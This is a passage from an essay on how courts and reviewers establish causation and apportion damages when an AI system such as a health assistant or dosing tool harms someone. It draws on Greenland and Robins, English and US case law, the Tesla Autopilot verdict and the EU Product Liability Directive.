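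Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, object that the rule also ignores timing. In their example, 24 former soldiers develop leukemia within 20 years of a nuclear weapons test, and 18 would have done so without the radiation. The relative risk is 1.33, so the formula gives 25%. But suppose the radiation made every case start five years early. Without it, six of the men would have fallen ill after the 20 years ended, which explains the six extra cases, and the other 18 would have fallen ill later within the period. All 24 men lost five healthy years to the radiation, but a court that required a doubled risk would compensate none of them.

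The same counts also fit an explanation in which the radiation gave six men leukemia and did nothing to the other 18. Greenland and Robins point out that a larger study would not help, because the two explanations predict the same counts. Only knowledge of how radiation causes leukemia could tell them apart.

Their objection is strongest for slow illnesses. If an AI system that sets drug doses brings kidney failure forward by three years, a study that counts failures over 20 years will miss most of the damage. Greenland and Robins suggest measuring healthy years lost in such cases. The objection matters much less for the man with the clot, whose injury would probably have happened that week or not at all.

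English law relaxes the usual test in cases of mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011) concerned a woman who died of it after working at a factory where the dust had raised her exposure to asbestos by about 18%. Her employer argued that the claim should fail because this was far short of doubling, but the UK Supreme Court unanimously held that claimants with this disease need only show that the employer materially increased the risk, because doctors can't identify which exposure caused the cancer. The exception is narrow, and somebody suing over an AI system in England would probably have to meet the ordinary test.

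### The standard of care selects the row

The injured patient's lawyer would like the court to use the ideal agent's 92%, and the company's lawyer would like it to use the zero in the no-AI row. But the court has to decide what conduct the law required of the company, and then ask what difference that conduct would have made.

If the court holds the service to a clinician's standard and finds that it fell short, the professional row applies. If the service owed only the care of an ordinary person, the matched-human row applies, and the patient needs evidence beyond the group rates because a minimum of 17% is not enough. Negligence law does not require ideal conduct, so the ideal-agent row doesn't apply. The no-AI row would apply if the company's fault was offering the service at all, perhaps after a regulator had ordered it to stop. In a product defect claim, the court may need a row that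 isn't in the table, such as the rate of harm with a safer design.

A judge's reasons for choosing the professional standard have to come from what the service did and what it led people to expect, not from the fact that this standard takes the patient past 50%. Those reasons would be the same if the professional rate were nine per 10,000.

Even the right row may need adjusting, because the professional rate of five per 10,000 is an average and the law requires only acceptable practice. If the least cautious practice that a responsible body of clinicians would defend leads to seven injuries per 10,000, the lower limit falls to 42%. At any baseline rate of six or more, the lower limit based on group rates alone does not exceed 50%.

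Other adjustments help the patient. Suppose three of the 12 injured people received exactly the advice that a competent clinician would have given. The company did not breach its duty to them, and a clinician would not have changed their outcomes. At least seven of the other nine would therefore have avoided injury with a clinician's advice, so for a patient who can show that the AI's advice was bad, the minimum rises from 58% (7 of 12) to 78% (7 of 9).

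Chance also affects the estimate. If the rates came from a single trial with 10,000 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the relative risk would run from about 0.85 to 6.8, so the minimum probability of necessity could be anywhere from zero to 85%. With a million people in each group, that range would narrow to between 54% and 62%. A civil court doesn't have to insist on 95% confidence, but it should know that an estimate of 58% based on 17 injuries could easily be wrong.

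In *Expert Evidence, "Naked Statistics" and Standards of Proof*, the legal scholar Tony Ward argues that group rates alone can in principle be enough for a claimant to win in English law, though many lawyers are uneasy about this. For Ward, the weight of the evidence matters as well as the probability it points to. His view is persuasive because evidence that sounds more personal usually relies on group rates too. A doctor who testifies that bad advice caused an injury, for example, is drawing on what usually happens to patients who get good advice. *INFERENCE*, a proposed method for medical evidence in court, likewise describes a comparison of risks as essential to every causation finding.

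Evidence about the individual should still change the figure when there is any. If the man with the clot had looked up a nurse line's number before he texted the assistant, he was more likely than the average user to have reached hospital without the assistant. If he had ignored a doctor's advice about the same leg a week earlier, even a perfect reply might have made no difference.

### Loss of chance

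The 50% threshold can make a company pay for more injuries than it caused, or for fewer. Suppose each of the 12 injuries is worth $1 million and the claimants' only evidence of causation is the group rates. Under the professional baseline, all 12 claimants win, so the company pays $12 million even if it caused only seven of the injuries. Under the matched-human baseline, it pays nothing, although it caused at least two. A company whose relative risk stayed at 1.9 could keep injuring people without paying damages.

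Some courts avoid this by compensating people for the chance they lost. In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), a Massachusetts doctor had failed to diagnose a man's stomach cancer. The jury found that the man had a 37.5% chance of survival when the doctor was negligent, and the state's highest court upheld an award of 37.5% of the damages for his death.

English courts have refused to award damages for physical injury in proportion to the chance of recovery that was lost. In *Hotson v East Berkshire Area Health Authority* (1987), a boy hurt his hip falling from a tree, and a hospital failed to diagnose the injury for five days. Prompt treatment would have given him a 25% chance of avoiding permanent disability. The trial judge awarded a quarter of full damages, but the House of Lords overturned the award because the fall had probably made the disability inevitable. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005),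 a doctor's mistake had reduced a cancer patient's chance of surviving ten years from 42% to 25%, and the House of Lords rejected the claim by three to two.

Now suppose that a nurse would have sent the man with the clot to hospital, but treatment that night had only a 40% chance of preventing the damage. He would lose in England. In Massachusetts he might recover 40% of his damages, but only if the courts extended the rule beyond medical malpractice to companies that run health assistants.

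English law more readily compensates a lost chance when that chance depended on what somebody else would have done. If an AI legal assistant carelessly gives a client the wrong filing deadline, and the client is then too late to bring a claim that had a 30% chance of winning £100,000, a court could award £30,000. The client would first have to show that he would probably have filed in time if he had been given the right date.

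The choice of baseline has a less dramatic effect when awards pay for lost chances, but it matters just as much. If awards followed the minimum probabilities, moving from the matched-human baseline to the professional one would raise each patient's award from about $170,000 to $580,000, so both sides would have reason to argue over every percentage point. The awards would also tend to be too low, because the percentages are minimums. Greenland and Robins made a similar criticism of Senator Orrin Hatch's 1980s proposal to pay people exposed to radiation in proportion to the share of cancers attributable to it. They warned that the usual way of calculating that share leaves out people whose cancer radiation merely brought on sooner.

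### Dividing the damages

Apportionment divides damages among several people who contributed to the same harm. Each person's share is a percentage, but it is not the probability that the person caused the harm. *Benavides v. Tesla* shows why the difference matters.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He bent down to pick up his phone, and the car went through a red light and a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible. The jury set compensation at about $129 million, including about $43 million from Tesla, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

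The 33% was Tesla's share of the responsibility, not the chance that it caused the death. If it had been the chance of causation, Tesla would have won, because the jury had to be satisfied that Tesla's conduct was a cause before it divided the responsibility. McGee's inattention and Tesla's design could both have been but-for causes. Tesla blamed McGee, who had his foot on the accelerator, and the crash would not have happened if he had been watching the road. The claimants argued that it also would not have happened if Tesla had kept drivers from using Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and had monitored their attention properly.

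The verdict against Tesla may not stand, as the appeal was still pending in late July 2026. On 9 July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the federal appeals court to overturn the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to 凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese report. That limit would reduce the punitive damages to about $129 million if the court counted only Tesla's share of the compensation. The attorneys general argue that excessive punitive damages discourage innovations that benefit society.

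Probabilities of causation can't serve directly as shares of liability, because they often add up to more than 100%. Greenland and Robins give the example of people who develop lung cancer only because they both smoked and worked with asbestos. Removing either exposure would have prevented the disease, so each counts as fully responsible.

The same thing happens when a faulty AI dosing tool and a careless pharmacist contribute to overdoses. Suppose the number of patients who suffer an overdose, out of 1,000, depends on whether the tool makes mistakes and whether the pharmacist does.

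| | Pharmacist checks properly | Pharmacist skips the check |
|---|---|---|
| Tool works | 2 | 6 |
| Tool is faulty | 4 | 20 |

With both faults present, 20 patients suffer an overdose. Repairing the tool would prevent at least 14 overdoses (70%), and a proper check would prevent at least 16 (80%). *Individual causal attribution in occupational disease claims* mentions Shapley values, which divide the total by averaging what each fault adds when it comes first and when it comes second. The tool's fault adds two overdoses if it comes first (from 2 to 4) and 14 if it comes second (from 6 to 20), for an average of eight. The pharmacist's fault adds four if it comes first and 16 if it comes second, for an average of ten. These averages add up to all 18 extra overdoses, so the tool's share is 44% and the pharmacist's is 56%.

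A court doesn't have to adopt those shares. Greenland and Robins regard the division as a legal problem rather than a scientific one, and note that asbestos companies usually had to compensate smokers in full. A jury could reasonably assign the tool's maker more than 44% if the maker had known about the fault and told nobody.

### The EU directive's presumptions

Many people hurt by an AI system will never have the rates needed for these calculations. The European Union's Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, helps them by letting courts presume some of what they would otherwise have to prove. It covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive. Member states have to write the new directive into their national laws.

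The claimant still has to prove the damage, and starts with the burden of proving a defect and a causal link. But the court must presume a defect in any of three situations:

- the company fails to disclose relevant evidence that the court has ordered it to produce
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that the claimant suffered
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use

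If the claimant establishes a defect and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court must presume that the defect caused the damage. If a court found the health assistant defective because it ignored reports of swelling, an untreated blood clot would be a typical result. The man with the clot would then not need trial data on how often nurses do better to prove causation.

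A further presumption covers claimants who would find it excessively difficult to prove the defect, the causal link or both, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity. They need only show that the defect or link in question is likely. The directive's preamble gives the example of a claimant who would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The directive sets no numerical threshold for "likely", so national courts will have to decide how much evidence is enough.

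The company can rebut any of these presumptions, but if the evidence leaves the question open, the side with the burden of proof loses. Suppose people were entitled to expect the health service to be as safe as a matched human. The probability of necessity is then somewhere between 17% and 100%, so the group rates don't show whether it is above or below 50%. On those figures alone, a patient who had to prove causation would lose, and so would a company that had to disprove it.

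Even with the presumptions, the court needs a baseline. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and the court has to decide how much safety that is. Under the directive, a product is not defective merely because a better one is already on the market or arrives later, so a claimant can't win just by showing that an ideal agent, or this year's best model, would have avoided the harm.

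### Reporting the finding

Courts have rules that limit their choice of baseline, but internal reviewers, regulators and expert witnesses often have more freedom. They can make their findings easier to trust by following a fixed procedure.

1. **Fix the baseline before seeing the estimates.** In an incident review, everybody knows that someone was hurt, but the person who chooses the baseline need not know the rates of harm. One person can choose it while another collects the data.
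2. **State the reason for it.** The reason should refer to the question and to what the AI did, and should make sense to someone who hasn't seen the results.
3. **Describe the comparator.** List the information, time and permissions it would have had, and give the branch point.
4. **Report the result as a range.** Give the lower and upper limits, the uncertainty in the rates, and any individual evidence that points to a higher or lower figure.
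5. **Show the results under the other baselines.** Mark clearly which one decides the question, so that nobody mistakes the others for alternative verdicts.
6. **Flag any switch.** Record the old baseline, the new one, the date, the reason and the result under both.

A finding on the invented health service might read: "The service gave medical advice, so we compared it with a qualified triage nurse who had the same messages. We chose this baseline before we received any data. At least 58% of the patients who suffered serious harm would have avoided it with the nurse's advice. Serious harm was 40% lower than it would have been with no AI service, but some of the injured patients may still have been better off without the service."

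Switching the baseline is sometimes right. A reviewer might start by comparing a chatbot with a sympathetic friend, because its maker described it as a companion, and then find from the logs that it was planning people's medication. A clinician would then be the better comparison. What the chatbot did justifies the switch, and would justify it equally if the new baseline made the chatbot look better.

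#### Signs of a convenient baseline

The clearest warning sign is a company that uses one baseline to sell a product and another to defend it. If it advertises expert advice, it can't easily argue after an injury that most people would have made the same mistake. Another warning sign is a report that counts every injury the product prevented compared with no AI, but counts as harm only the injuries that an ordinary person would have avoided. In the health service example, that report would list eight injuries prevented and two caused, and omit the seven that a professional would have avoided.

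A switch of baseline between breach and causation is easy to miss. Suppose a court has found that the health assistant should have told the man with the clot to go to hospital. The company may fairly argue that he would have ignored that advice, because the question is what would have happened if the assistant had done its job. If the company argues that, without the assistant, he would have asked nobody, it has switched to the no-AI baseline, which does not answer that question.

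Claimants and their experts can do the same. They may call an ideal agent "reasonable", compare the AI with the best nurse in the hospital, or assume the nurse could see the man's leg, which the assistant never saw. A comparator described in odd detail deserves suspicion, whichever side proposes it. "A nurse in her first month, near the end of a double shift" may accurately describe the person the AI replaced, but she may also be the only nurse who would have done as badly.

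None of these signs proves bad faith, since people can persuade themselves that the baseline that suits them is the natural one. A reviewer can test whether a side's choice is self-serving by describing a similar accident involving a competitor's product, without any figures, and asking each side which baseline it would use. A company that would hold its competitor to a clinician's standard has little basis for objecting to the same standard for its own product.
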